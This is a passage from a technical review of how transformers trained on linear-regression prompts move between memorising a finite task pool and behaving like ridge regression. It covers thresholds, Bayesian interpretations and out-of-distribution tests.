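Raventós and colleagues examined these gaps by testing on tasks between two pool vectors. They rescaled each intermediate vector to the average length of its two endpoints. Without this step, the midpoint of two orthogonal vectors would have half their squared length, and the task would look easier because its labels were smaller. The rescaled midpoint lies at 45 degrees to both endpoints, and predicting with either endpoint instead would add a mean squared error of about 59% of the label variance.

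With $2^5$ tasks in the pool, the network's error matched the pool predictor's along the whole path and was higher than ridge regression's in the middle. With $2^{10}$ tasks, the network did better than the pool predictor in the middle but worse than ridge regression. With $2^{15}$ tasks, it did as well as ridge regression along the whole path, while the pool predictor still failed at the midpoint.

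For a more direct comparison, they replaced each pool vector with a small Gaussian cloud of variance $\epsilon^2$ and computed the posterior mean under the resulting prior. Each cloud contributes a ridge estimate, with penalty $\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$, that shrinks toward the cloud's centre instead of zero.

The smoothed pool predictor averages these estimates, weighting each by the likelihood of the labels under its cloud. In the one-dimensional example with $\epsilon^2 = 0.25$, the two estimates are 0.75 and −0.25, with weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The prediction is 0.63, between the pool predictor's 0.96 and ridge's 0.40.

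Raventós and colleagues chose the $\epsilon$ that minimised the smoothed predictor's error on new tasks, which gave that predictor an advantage in the comparison. The network still outperformed it for pools of $2^{13}$ tasks or more, so this kind of smoothing cannot explain the network's accuracy on new tasks.

The family of smoothed predictors is narrower than it needs to be, though. Centring a Gaussian of variance $\epsilon^2$ on each vector drawn with variance 1 gives a prior with total variance $1 + \epsilon^2$, so smoothing always makes the prior too wide. If the centres were also multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$, the total variance would stay at 1, and at $\epsilon = 1$ the predictor would be exactly ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2$. The experiment therefore rules out a memory of blurred copies of the original vectors, but not one in which the vectors are both blurred and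 shrunk toward zero.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold depends on the problem and on the network. All the values in the table come from where curves for different amounts of training cross.

| Network | Problem | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Small (4 layers, width 64) | 8 dimensions, Gaussian tasks | between 2^11 and 2^12 |
| Base (8 layers, width 128) | 8 dimensions, Gaussian tasks | between 2^14 and 2^15 |
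| Base | 8 dimensions, Laplace tasks | between 2^14 and 2^15 |
| Larger (12 layers, width 256) | 8 dimensions, Gaussian tasks | about 2^14 |
| Larger | 16 dimensions, Gaussian tasks | about 2^15 |
| Larger | 32 dimensions, Gaussian tasks | about 2^16 |

When Raventós and colleagues varied the dimension, they gave each prompt twice as many examples as dimensions and raised the noise variance with the dimension, from 0.25 to 0.5 and 1, which kept the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension did. The number of tasks the pool predictor needs grows much faster. Keeping the nearest pool vector as close, relative to the typical size of a task, as it is with $2^{15}$ tasks in 8 dimensions would take roughly $2^{28}$ tasks in 16 dimensions and more than $2^{50}$ in 32.

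The largest pool they tried, with $2^{20}$ tasks, shows the same contrast. The network stayed close to ridge at every dimension, while the pool predictor moved further from ridge as the dimension grew. This is the strongest evidence that the pool predictor's similarity to ridge does not by itself explain why networks above the threshold resemble ridge.

Model size has a less regular effect. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, as one would expect if a larger network can memorise more tasks. By the usual count of weights per layer, the base network is about eight times as large as the small one, and its threshold is about eight times as high. But widening the base network further did not raise the threshold, so the threshold is not simply proportional to model size.

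A simple lack of storage does not explain the threshold either. The base network's layers have about 1.6 million weights, while a pool at the threshold consists of only about 200,000 numbers. The network would also have to compare the prompt with every stored task, which may be harder than storing them.

Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, over three orders of magnitude. The threshold fell consistently, but the networks above it became less similar to ridge. An experimenter who reported only the threshold would miss the poorer approximation to ridge. Raventós and colleagues suggest that some implicit form of regularisation causes the transition in networks trained without weight decay.

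Raventós and colleagues used Laplace tasks to check whether the effect is specific to Gaussian ones. Each weight comes from a Laplace distribution, which produces more values near zero and more extreme values than a Gaussian with the same variance. Ridge regression is not the Bayes predictor for these tasks, and the posterior mean has no convenient formula, so they used a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks as an approximate reference.

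The threshold was in the same range as before, and beyond it more data brought the network's error on new tasks down toward that of the reference. This suggests that a network trained on a large pool learns the distribution behind the tasks rather than defaulting to ridge. The comparison would be more conclusive if it included ridge regression, since the gap between ridge and the reference determines how clearly the experiment can tell them apart.

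### Thresholds from other experiments

Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment in 8 dimensions with a noise variance of 0.125 and a two-layer network of 2.65 million parameters. They built each larger pool by adding tasks to the smaller ones, so all their networks had one task in common and could be compared on it. After full training, networks resembled the pool predictor if their pool had up to 128 tasks and ridge regression if it had 362 or more. Networks trained on 182 or 256 tasks ended in between.

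That transition comes at a pool size about a hundredth of the one Raventós and colleagues found for their base network, even though the network has more parameters. The studies differ in depth, noise level, training procedure and criterion. Carroll and colleagues classify a network by where it ends up rather than by the direction in which more data moves it. A threshold of $2^{14}$ tasks is therefore specific to one experimental set-up and is not a general estimate of how many tasks a transformer needs.

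Lu and colleagues find a much earlier transition for a single layer of linear attention. With long prompts, it occurs when the number of tasks is about equal to the number of dimensions, which would be about 8 tasks in 8 dimensions. Such a layer applies one fixed matrix to its estimate, so it cannot compute the likelihood weights of the pool predictor and can learn little more than which directions the tasks occupy. Once the pool covers all directions, there is hardly anything left to memorise. The transition is different in deep networks because they can approximate the pool predictor and do so when the pool is small.

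Whether a network resembles ridge may also depend on the task in the prompt. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) report in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* that a single network can retrieve known tasks in a Bayesian way and learn new ones from the prompt differently. Detecting the first behaviour requires testing on pool tasks, and detecting the second may require testing on new ones.

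### What a match with ridge leaves open

The pool experiment is a strong test of which prior a network uses, but a weak test of how it computes its predictions. Neither ridge regression nor gradient descent from zero with fixed settings uses the pool, so a network that ran many small gradient steps would differ from the pool predictor in the same way as one that solved the ridge equations directly.

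The test separates ridge from the pool predictor much more easily than from gradient flow. After 15 examples in 8 dimensions, ridge's error per dimension is about 0.03. By the bound of Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, optimally stopped gradient flow differs from ridge by at most about 0.007. On new tasks, the pool predictor with $2^{15}$ tasks differs from ridge by about 0.1. A network could therefore be clearly closer to ridge than to the pool predictor and still be too inaccurate to show whether ridge or slow gradient descent describes it better.

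Raventós and colleagues do not claim to settle this point. They say they study the effect of task diversity and not the mechanism, and they use isotropic inputs throughout. An experimenter could address both questions with one set of networks by training on pools above and below the threshold, then testing on fresh tasks with the singular values of the inputs chosen in advance. Results on the fresh tasks would show whether the network depends on its pool, and the shrinkage factors at those singular values would show whether its predictions fit ridge better than a few large gradient steps.

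## Whether the ridge-like behaviour is non-Bayesian

Raventós and colleagues call transformers trained on large task pools non-Bayesian, even though these networks predict almost like ridge regression, which is itself a posterior mean. They argue that ideal Bayesian inference on the actual training distribution would produce the pool predictor, which has a lower training loss. Others reply that the networks are Bayesian with a different prior, or that the Bayesian inference happens during training. The two sides partly mean different things by "Bayesian", so it helps to ask what result would refute each claim.

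### Three claims and what would refute them

The narrowest claim is that a network's predictions equal the posterior mean under a uniform prior over its own pool of tasks. This claim is false if the network's error stays above the pool predictor's on pool tasks or is well below it on new tasks. Both occur with large pools, so the networks are non-Bayesian in this sense, and none of the later papers disputes this.

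A looser claim is that the network uses some other prior, such as $N(0, I)$. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* points out that ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for the distribution that produced the pool. The looser claim is testable only if a single prior must account for the predictions on every prompt; otherwise, its supporters could choose a prior to fit the results. Blurring each vector in the pool gives one candidate prior, which has already failed this test. No single prior would account for early-stopped gradient flow, because the prior that reproduces it changes with the prompt's inputs.

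If the network outputs a probability distribution for each label, a further test is to compare its predictions for the same query before and after adding an example to the context, with that example's label sampled from the network's own distribution. Under any fixed prior, the average of the new predictions equals the old one, so a systematic drift would show that the network is not updating any prior by Bayes' rule.

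The third claim is that training resembles Bayesian inference over whole predictors, with a prior that favours simple predictors and evidence that favours those with lower loss. The pool predictor has the lowest loss for every finite pool, so the network should always learn it eventually. A network that could represent the pool predictor but kept implementing ridge regression however long it trained would refute this claim.

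### From ridge to the pool predictor

Panwar and colleagues had noticed that a transformer's error on new tasks can fall and then rise again during training. Carroll and colleagues later tracked this error in two-layer networks over 150,000 training steps of 1,024 prompts each. With pools of 16 to 128 tasks, the error fell towards ridge regression's and later rose to the pool predictor's. With 6 or 8 tasks it fell only part of the way, and with 182 or 256 it rose only part of the way.

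| Tasks in the pool | Step with the lowest error on new tasks | Closest predictor after 150,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | pool predictor |
| 32 | 3,180 | pool predictor |
| 64 | 9,200 | pool predictor |
| 128 | 14,700 | pool predictor |
| 256 | 29,700 | between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge |

An experimenter who tests only one checkpoint can therefore identify the wrong predictor. Someone who tested the 128-task network after 14,700 steps would have found it at its most ridge-like, with 90% of training still to come. Testing several checkpoints avoids this mistake, but the step numbers do not apply to other experiments. Carroll and colleagues raised the learning rate steadily over the first 50,000 steps, and every network with 724 tasks or fewer reached its lowest error during that period.

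The network with 512 tasks is a borderline case. It ended near ridge regression, yet its error on new tasks was lowest less than a quarter of the way through training. The later increase may be random fluctuation, since the test set contained only 512 prompts, or the start of a very slow move towards the pool predictor. For pools of 1,024 tasks or more, the lowest error always came at step 138,000 or later.

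Error on new tasks cannot show how the predictions on pool tasks changed. Carroll and colleagues therefore gave every checkpoint the same 512 prompts, all from one task that every pool contained, and applied principal component analysis to the predictions. The second component tracked the difference between ridge and the pool predictor, and networks trained on intermediate-sized pools detoured towards ridge along this component. However, the first two components explained only 27.5% of the variance, and principal component analysis tends to produce curves with turning points from any gradually changing series. Carroll and colleagues trust the detour only because the error on new tasks also shows it.

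The predictions after two to four examples contributed most to the second component, so an average over all 16 positions dilutes the informative ones.

### Trading loss against complexity

To explain the detour, Carroll and colleagues borrow a result from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference in models such as neural networks where many parameter settings give the same function. After $n$ training samples, the posterior probability near a solution depends mainly on

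$$F = n\,\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that acts like an effective number of parameters. A lower $F$ means a higher probability. If the pool predictor has the lower loss by $\Delta\ell$ and the higher complexity by $\Delta\lambda$, it overtakes ridge once

$$\frac{n}{\log n} > \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}.$$

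With $\Delta\lambda = 50$ and $\Delta\ell = 0.01$, for example, this happens at about 54,500 samples. Halving the loss difference delays it to about 117,000.

For very small pools, the pool predictor should be both simpler and more accurate than ridge, so training should go straight to it. For intermediate pools, it should be more accurate but also more complex, so training should reach ridge first and the pool predictor later. As the pool grows, the pool predictor's accuracy advantage shrinks and its extra complexity increases, so ridge should last longer.

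Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ from how much the loss rises when they perturb the trained weights. The estimates for networks that ended at the pool predictor rose with pool size and passed the value for ridge around the pool sizes where the detour begins, as the account requires. But above 32 tasks the estimates stopped rising, which the account does not predict. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only approximate the pool predictor. Nobody can measure the pool predictor's complexity for the largest pools, because training never produces a network that implements it.

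The formula describes Bayesian inference, whereas the networks learn by gradient descent, so it predicts the order of events but not the step at which they occur. It also predicts that ridge-like behaviour eventually disappears for every finite pool, but this did not happen with large pools. Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations: too little capacity, too little training, weights that become harder to change, and training that does not follow Bayesian inference, which they call "non-Bayesian pre-training". They reach no firm conclusion.

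### A weighted average with three fitted numbers

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* turns the same idea into a numerical prediction. After $N$ training steps on a pool of $M$ tasks, it models the network's output as

$$\hat y = p\,\hat y_{\mathrm{pool}} + (1-p)\,\hat y_{\mathrm{ridge}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},$$

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) \;-\; \ln 2\,\bigl(K_{\mathrm{pool}}(M)^{\beta} - K_{\mathrm{ridge}}^{\beta}\bigr).$$

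Here $\Delta L$ is the pool predictor's advantage in training loss, and $K$ is the compressed size of each predictor's code and data. The pool predictor must store the pool, so $K_{\mathrm{pool}}$ grows with $M$. The exponent $\alpha$ makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of steps, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for complexity.

The model has three free parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, for each combination of network width, prompt length and dimension. The researchers fitted them to checkpoints from 11 training runs, then used them to predict the networks' behaviour at other pool sizes and training times. An earlier method that fits a separate weight to every condition would often need more than 900 parameters. In linear regression, the model explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions, and the paper reports almost perfect predictions for both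 fitted and held-out conditions.

The 97% is less demanding than it sounds. On long prompts from pool tasks, ridge and the pool predictor nearly agree, so almost any weighting of the two would explain much of the variance. Better evidence comes from a score that is 0 for a network identical to ridge and 1 for one identical to the pool predictor:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(\text{network},\text{ridge}) - d(\text{network},\text{pool})}{d(\text{ridge},\text{pool})}\right),$$

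where $d$ is the distance between predictions. The fitted weight $p$ had a correlation of 0.99 with this score, although the researchers had not fitted it to the score. However, a network equally far from both predictors scores 0.5 whether it averages them or resembles neither, so the score needs the absolute distances beside it.

The weight $p$ depends on the training run but not on the prompt. A network that acted on one prior, with half its probability on the pool and half on $N(0, I)$, would also output a weighted average of the two predictors, but its weights would change with the examples. For the earlier one-dimensional pool $\{-1, +1\}$, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$ in every example, the predictions for $x = 1$ are:

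| Predictor | After 1 example | After 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pool predictor | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Ridge regression | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Equal average with fixed weights | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Bayes predictor for the half-and-half prior | 0.64 | 0.49 |

After 16 examples from a new task, the Bayesian predictor with the half-and-half prior gives the pool almost no weight, while the fixed average still gives it half. New tasks therefore separate the two predictors well. The paper fits and tests its formula only on prompts from pool tasks, where the two predictors converge, so the formula's success there does not show that the weights are independent of the prompt.

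### Whether memorisation continues with large pools

The paper also disputes the finding that, above the task-diversity threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge. It reports that the score keeps rising slowly towards the pool predictor even for large pools, and illustrates this with networks that predict the colours of balls drawn from an urn.

The two findings can both be true. Suppose ridge and the pool predictor are 0.25 apart, and further training reduces a network's distance from ridge from 0.10 to 0.08 and its distance from the pool predictor from 0.30 to 0.25. The network has moved closer to ridge, as Raventós and colleagues found, yet its score has risen from 0.10 to 0.16. To refute their result, an experimenter would have to show that the absolute distance from ridge increases with further training on linear regression above the threshold.

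Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the training time at which the two predictors have equal weight:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\bigl(K_{\mathrm{pool}}(M)^\beta - K_{\mathrm{ridge}}^\beta\bigr)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, halving the loss difference would quadruple this time, whereas in the formula of Carroll and colleagues, halving it slightly more than doubles the number of samples. Growth in the urn experiments was faster than linear, as predicted, but the last two networks to switch did so later than predicted. This $N^*$ marks the halfway point between the predictors, while the steps in the earlier table mark the closest approach to ridge, so the two are not comparable.

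As the pool grows, the loss difference approaches zero and $N^*$ can exceed any feasible training time. The account then predicts lasting ridge-like behaviour, as a genuine threshold would. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could fit the three parameters on small pools, choose a larger pool whose predicted $N^*$ is still feasible to reach, and train well past it. If the model still behaved like ridge regression, that would count against the formula, whereas a switch near the predicted $N^*$ would suggest that the threshold moves with training time.

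### A threshold without any preference for simplicity

Lu and colleagues derive a threshold in a model where neither account is needed. They simplify a single layer of linear attention so that training it becomes a ridge regression problem with about $d^2$ unknowns. They let the dimension $d$, the prompt length $n$ and the pool size $M$ grow in proportion, and the number of training prompts $P$ grow as $d^2$. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations in about 100 dimensions agree with it.

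When prompts are long and training prompts are plentiful, their measure of memorisation, the error on new tasks minus the error on pool tasks, approaches

$$\left(1-\frac{M}{d}\right)\left(1+\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot\frac{P}{nd}\right) \quad \text{for } M<d, \qquad 0 \quad \text{for } M>d,$$

where $\rho$ is the noise variance relative to that of the noiseless labels. Without noise, this is the average fraction of a new task's squared length that lies outside the directions spanned by the pool, which the layer learns to ignore.

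The layer cannot represent the pool predictor, so its threshold is not evidence that training favours simple solutions. The threshold is proportional to the dimension, as it roughly was in the deep networks of Raventós and colleagues. However, their threshold was about 2,000 tasks per dimension, compared with one in the theory. The shared scaling is suggestive, but the experiments covered only three values of the dimension.

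Lu and colleagues also trained a transformer with two blocks of softmax attention and feed-forward layers on a fixed set of $10d^2$ prompts (only 4,000 in 20 dimensions), repeated thousands of times. Its memorisation measure approached zero at fewer than one task per dimension in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. A measure near zero means that the errors on pool tasks and new tasks are similar, which can happen when both are large, so this result does not show that a few dozen tasks are enough for a transformer to learn ridge regression.

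### Sampling the prior from a network's own predictions

All these comparisons use point predictions, and different priors can give the same point prediction. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* describes a case with two weights and one example, which has input $(1, 1)$ and label 1. A Gaussian prior and a sparse prior both have posterior mean $(0.5, 0.5)$, so both predict 0 for the query $(1, -1)$. The Gaussian posterior puts most of its probability on values near 0, while the sparse posterior puts it on two separate values, one on each side of 0.

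Varying the prompt would remove this particular ambiguity, which depends on the two inputs being equal. In principle, exact point predictions on enough prompts determine the prior completely. If $m(y)$ is the density of the label vector for given inputs $X$, and the noise is Gaussian with known variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean satisfies Tweedie's formula:

$$X\hat w(y) = y + \sigma^2\,\nabla \log m(y).$$

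Knowing $\hat w$ for every $y$ therefore gives $m$, and removing the effect of the noise from $m$ gives the prior over $Xw$. With at least $d$ examples in general position, that prior determines the prior over $w$. In practice, removing the noise turns small prediction errors into large errors in the recovered prior, so an approximate match between point predictions leaves many priors possible.

The paper, published in July 2026, uses predictive Monte Carlo to sample the prior instead. The researchers start with an empty prompt, draw a random input and sample its label from the network's predicted distribution. They add the pair to the prompt and repeat until there are 56 pairs. Least squares on the completed sequence then gives one sample of $w$. If the network updates a fixed prior consistently, many samples approximate that prior. Starting from a real prompt gives samples from the posterior.

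For a pool of 8 tasks, 3,000 samples from empty prompts clustered around the pool vectors. On prompts from pool tasks, the sampled posterior also closely matched the pool predictor's. This is stronger evidence for Bayesian inference with the pool as prior than a match between point predictions, because whole distributions match. But on new tasks, the samples matched neither reference posterior. The network may differ from both on these tasks, or its predictions may be too inconsistent for the method to work. The researchers could not tell which.

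As the pool grew, the sampled posterior moved from the pool predictor's posterior towards the one under the Gaussian prior, on both pool tasks and new tasks. With 32 tasks, it first approached the Gaussian posterior during training and later returned to the pool posterior, so the temporary shift that Carroll and colleagues found is not limited to point predictions. These results fit the claim that networks trained on large pools predict using a different prior, but they do not yet establish it, because the researchers did not check that the networks' predictions meet the method's consistency conditions.

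Samples from empty prompts could not clearly distinguish the two priors when the pool was large, because the researchers compared whole distributions, and a few thousand draws from a pool of $2^{15}$ vectors look much like draws from the Gaussian that produced the pool. Measuring each sample's distance to its nearest pool vector would be more sensitive. In 8 dimensions with noise variance 0.25, estimating a sample by least squares on 56 pairs adds a squared error of only about 0.005 per dimension, while the squared distance from a fresh Gaussian task to the nearest of $2^{15}$ pool vectors is about 0.12 per dimension. Samples as far from the pool as fresh tasks would be direct evidence that the network had not kept the pool as its prior.

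## Prompts outside the training range

A network that has learned a generally valid regression method should also work on prompts unlike any in its training data. Several groups have tested this with larger labels or inputs, inputs in directions that never occurred in training, and tasks from a region that training left out. Networks often fail these tests, and researchers disagree about how to interpret the failures.

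### Three exact properties

Least squares, ridge regression with a fixed $\lambda$ and $k$-step gradient descent all return weighted sums of the example inputs. Their predictions for a query $x$ have the form

$$f(X, y, x) = (Xx)^\top\, h(XX^\top)\, y,$$

where $h(XX^\top)\,y$ is the vector of coefficients $a$ from the discussion of short prompts, and only $h$ differs between the estimators. Three properties follow, and an experimenter can check them without knowing $\lambda$, $\eta$ or $k$.

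The formula is linear in $y$, so doubling every label doubles the prediction. Reordering the examples does not change the prediction, because $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$ do not depend on the order. Rotating all the inputs, including the query, while keeping the labels fixed preserves the inner products between inputs, so the prediction stays the same and the implied weight vector rotates with the inputs.

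The pool predictor also doesn't depend on the order of the examples, because its likelihoods are products over examples, but it lacks the other two properties. In the earlier example with the pool $\{-1, +1\}$ and a single label of 0.5, doubling the label raises the pool predictor's prediction only from 0.96 to 1.00, while ridge regression's goes from 0.40 to 0.80. Rotating the inputs can also change the pool predictor's prediction. If the pool contains only the vector $(1, 0)$, the prediction is always the query's first coordinate, so a quarter turn of all the inputs changes the prediction for the query $(1, 0)$ from 1 to 0.

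A failure on a shuffled or rotated prompt is easier to interpret than a failure on a prompt with doubled labels. With isotropic Gaussian inputs and tasks, shuffling or rotating a prompt leaves its probability in training unchanged, so a network that fails on the new prompt has failed within its training range. Doubling the labels makes the prompt less probable.

Scaling the inputs separates the candidates. If all inputs double and the labels stay the same, least squares predictions don't change. Ridge regression makes the predictions it would make if $\lambda$ were a quarter as large, and gradient descent makes those it would make if its step size were four times as large. With enough steps, gradient descent diverges in every direction where $4\eta s^2$ exceeds 2.

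### Larger and smaller prompts

Garg and colleagues multiplied either the weight vector or all the inputs by a factor $c$ and tested their 20-dimensional network with 40 examples. Their labels have no noise, so scaling the weights is the same as scaling the labels. Always predicting zero on scaled prompts gives a normalised error of $c^2$ instead of 1, so the table also shows each error as a fraction of $c^2$.

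| Factor c | Scaled weights: error | Fraction of c² | Scaled inputs: error | Fraction of c² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.011 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.043 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.003 | 0.58 | 0.06 |

The network nearly passes the label test. Its fractional error never exceeds about 1%, but it varies with scale, which would not happen if the network were exactly linear in the labels.

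The network does much worse with scaled inputs, and it fails in ways that none of the main candidates would. When inputs are a third of their usual length, its error is 2.7 times that of always predicting zero. On noiseless prompts with shortened inputs, least squares, ridge regression and any gradient descent that was stable at the original scale all have shrinkage factors between 0 and 1, so they can do no worse than predicting zero. When inputs are three times their usual length, the network's error is only 6% of the label variance. At that scale, gradient descent with the step size that converges fastest on ordinary prompts would diverge, multiplying the error in the strongest direction by about −16 at every step.

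Scaled inputs are also further from the training data than scaled weights are. A weight vector at least twice the typical length has a probability of about four in a billion, so the 32 million training tasks probably included none. But the individual labels it produces are within the range seen in training. Even when the weights are three times their usual scale, a few in every thousand training labels are larger than a typical test label. Scaling the inputs, by contrast, makes every input in the prompt improbable. Garg and colleagues also found that errors on scaled inputs varied widely between training runs, even in 10 dimensions, so networks that agree on ordinary prompts can fail differently outside the training range. Larger networks were not consistently better.

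The network is more robust when only the query is scaled. Its error changed little when the query was up to twice as long or up to 16 times shorter. Every candidate, including the pool predictor, is linear in the query, so this result does not distinguish them.

### Tasks from a bounded range

The effect of larger labels is much stronger if the training distribution has a sharp cutoff. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained 12-layer networks on noiseless functions $a + bx$, which is linear regression on the inputs 1 and $x$. They drew $a$, $b$ and $x$ uniformly from $[-1, 1]$, and trained several variants of the network in the same way. At test time they kept the distribution of $x$ the same but drew $a$ and $b$ from $[-c, c]$.

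The table gives mean squared errors. The last two rows come from theory, and least squares has zero error in every column.

| Predictor | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 5 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.1 |
| Trained without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 36.0 |
| Trained with linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 3.47 | 29.7 |
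| Set regressor (no attention or normalisation) | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 41.9 |
| Transformer with a built-in ridge step | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Bayes predictor for the training prior, long prompts | 0 | 0.22 | 1.19 | 5.69 | 32.4 |
| Always zero | 0.44 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

If a predictor is linear in the labels, its error should grow as $c^2$. The error of kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel did so, rising from 0.000022 at $c = 1$ to 0.0023 at $c = 10$. The transformer's error increased more than 4,000-fold between $c = 1$ and $c = 2$, compared with the fourfold increase expected of a linear predictor. In a separate test, Naim and colleagues multiplied the labels of ordinary prompts directly, and the network's predictions grew much more slowly than the labels.

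Part of the explanation is a proof about the architecture. Many transformers, including GPT-2, normalise the last hidden vector before reading the prediction from it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's $m$ entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies entry $i$ by a learned number $\gamma_i$ and adds a learned vector $\beta$. After the division, the vector has length at most $\sqrt m$, however large it was before. If the readout is an inner product with a fixed vector $r$, then for every prompt

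$$|f| \;\le\; \lVert r \rVert \left(\max_i |\gamma_i|\,\sqrt m + \lVert \beta \rVert\right).$$

Naim and colleagues prove the same for any continuous readout. A non-constant linear function has no largest value, so such a network must fail on some prompts. This refutes the claim that the network equals least squares everywhere. But the bound may lie far above the training labels, so the proof does not explain why the failure begins at $c = 2$.

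If the network computed the right answer internally and the final normalisation layer merely limited its output, removing that layer should help. Removing it from the trained network raised the error to 434 even on ordinary prompts, but this is weak evidence because the readout had learned to work with normalised vectors. A fairer test is to train a new network without the layer. That network was excellent on ordinary prompts but failed on larger tasks almost exactly as the original had. It could produce larger outputs without the bound, but it had not learned in training how to respond to larger labels.

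Naim and colleagues propose that attention is a second cause. If the highest attention score exceeds every other score by at least $\Delta$, softmax gives that position at least $1/(1 + (n-1)e^{-\Delta})$ of the weight over $n$ positions. With 40 positions and $\Delta = 5$, this is 79%. When Naim and colleagues moved the query outside the training range but kept the examples within it, first-layer attention concentrated on the equivalent of about two positions.

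Concentrated attention may make the failure worse, but the variants in the table suggest that the failure can occur without it. The network trained with linear attention, which has no softmax, failed in the same way. The set regressor, which averages learned features of the examples and has neither attention nor a final normalisation layer, did worse. These models share the range of their training data. When Naim and colleagues drew the training inputs and coefficients from $[-5, 5]$ instead, the failure moved outward with the range, and the error was still 0.03 at $c = 5$ but rose to 1.61 at $c = 10$.

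The variant with a built-in ridge step stayed accurate because its predictions are linear in the labels by design. Its transformer part never receives the labels, which enter only through an exact ridge solution. Dividing each prompt's labels by their own scale and multiplying the prediction by that scale would also make almost any predictor pass the doubling test. Naim and colleagues also tried this rescaling, which helped on much larger tasks but raised the error on ordinary prompts to 0.10. Passing the doubling test is therefore weak evidence for least squares unless the architecture could have failed it.

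There is also a Bayesian reading of these results. Under the training prior, $a$ and $b$ cannot leave $[-1, 1]$. A noiseless prompt with $b = 5$ is then impossible, but if the Bayes predictor allows for a tiny amount of noise, it chooses the permitted coefficients that fit best. On long prompts this means cutting $a$ and $b$ off at ±1, which gives an expected squared error of

$$\frac{4(c-1)^3}{9c}.$$

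From $c = 3$ to $c = 10$, the transformer's error is between about 52% and 97% of this value. So a failure that looks like a regression algorithm breaking down is also roughly what the Bayes predictor for the training distribution would produce. Bayesian prediction would also explain the milder results of Garg and colleagues, because a Gaussian prior is unbounded and its noiseless Bayes predictor is least squares for tasks of any size. Because different predictions can have similar errors, an experimenter should also check whether the network's implied slope stays near 1 when the true slope is 5.

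The prior cannot explain every failure in the paper. Naim and colleagues trained another network on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. The error rose sharply, even though the inputs were no larger in magnitude. A Bayes predictor with the same prior over tasks would handle these prompts without difficulty, because its formula does not depend on where the inputs lie.

### Input directions absent from training

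In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) ran a similar test in 20 dimensions. They chose a random 10-dimensional subspace $A$ and trained a GPT-2-style network on noiseless prompts whose inputs all lay in $A$. They then tested it on inputs from $A$, from the orthogonal complement $B$, and from the whole space.

Moving the inputs from $A$ to $B$ only rotates them, which leaves the problem just as difficult for least squares, and 10 examples still suffice. The network did well on $A$ but much worse on $B$, so it clearly fails the rotation test.

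Perhaps the network performs least squares on the part of each input that lies in $A$ and ignores the rest. Hill and colleagues tested this with a control that projects the inputs onto $A$, keeps the original labels and then applies least squares. They compared the two on blended inputs,

$$x = t\,x_A + (1-t)\,x_B,$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two parts of an ordinary Gaussian input. The control makes errors for two reasons: it misses the query's $B$ part, and the $B$ parts of the examples act as label noise. With 40 examples and $t = 1/2$, its expected error is about 67% of the label variance. The network's error rose gradually as $t$ fell, but it did not match the control's, so this simple explanation is wrong.

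The failure is less surprising given that the training inputs had no component in $B$, so the loss did not depend on how the network's first layer treats such components. With plain gradient descent, the weights applied to them would stay at their random initial values. Inputs from $B$ then reach the later layers in a form those layers never learned to use. This would happen whether the later layers ran least squares, gradient descent or something else on inputs from $A$.

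Hill and colleagues report very similar results when they restricted the tasks to a subspace and left the inputs unrestricted. They say the analysis is identical, but the two experiments differ as tests of predictors. If every training task lies in $A$, the Bayes predictor for the training distribution also fails on tasks from $B$, as with any low-rank prior. If only the inputs are restricted, the Bayes predictor is least squares, which works on $B$. Therefore, only the restricted-input experiment counts against both the Bayes predictor and least squares.

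They also compared the predictors within the training distribution. Once the examples determined the answer, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude below the network's. The network therefore does not compute exact least squares, but the size of the ratio means little, since only rounding limits the accuracy of least squares on noiseless data. Their ridge baseline had a similar gap to least squares, so the comparison does not separate the network from ridge regression with a small penalty.

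### Why the earlier subspace test succeeded

Garg and colleagues had also drawn test inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional input space, and their network adapted well, with an error of 0.00057 after 40 examples. In another test, they fixed the sign of each coordinate across all the examples, which placed the example inputs in one orthant, the higher-dimensional version of a quadrant, while the query remained an ordinary Gaussian input. The errors were 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40, compared with 0.02 and 0.0006 on standard prompts.

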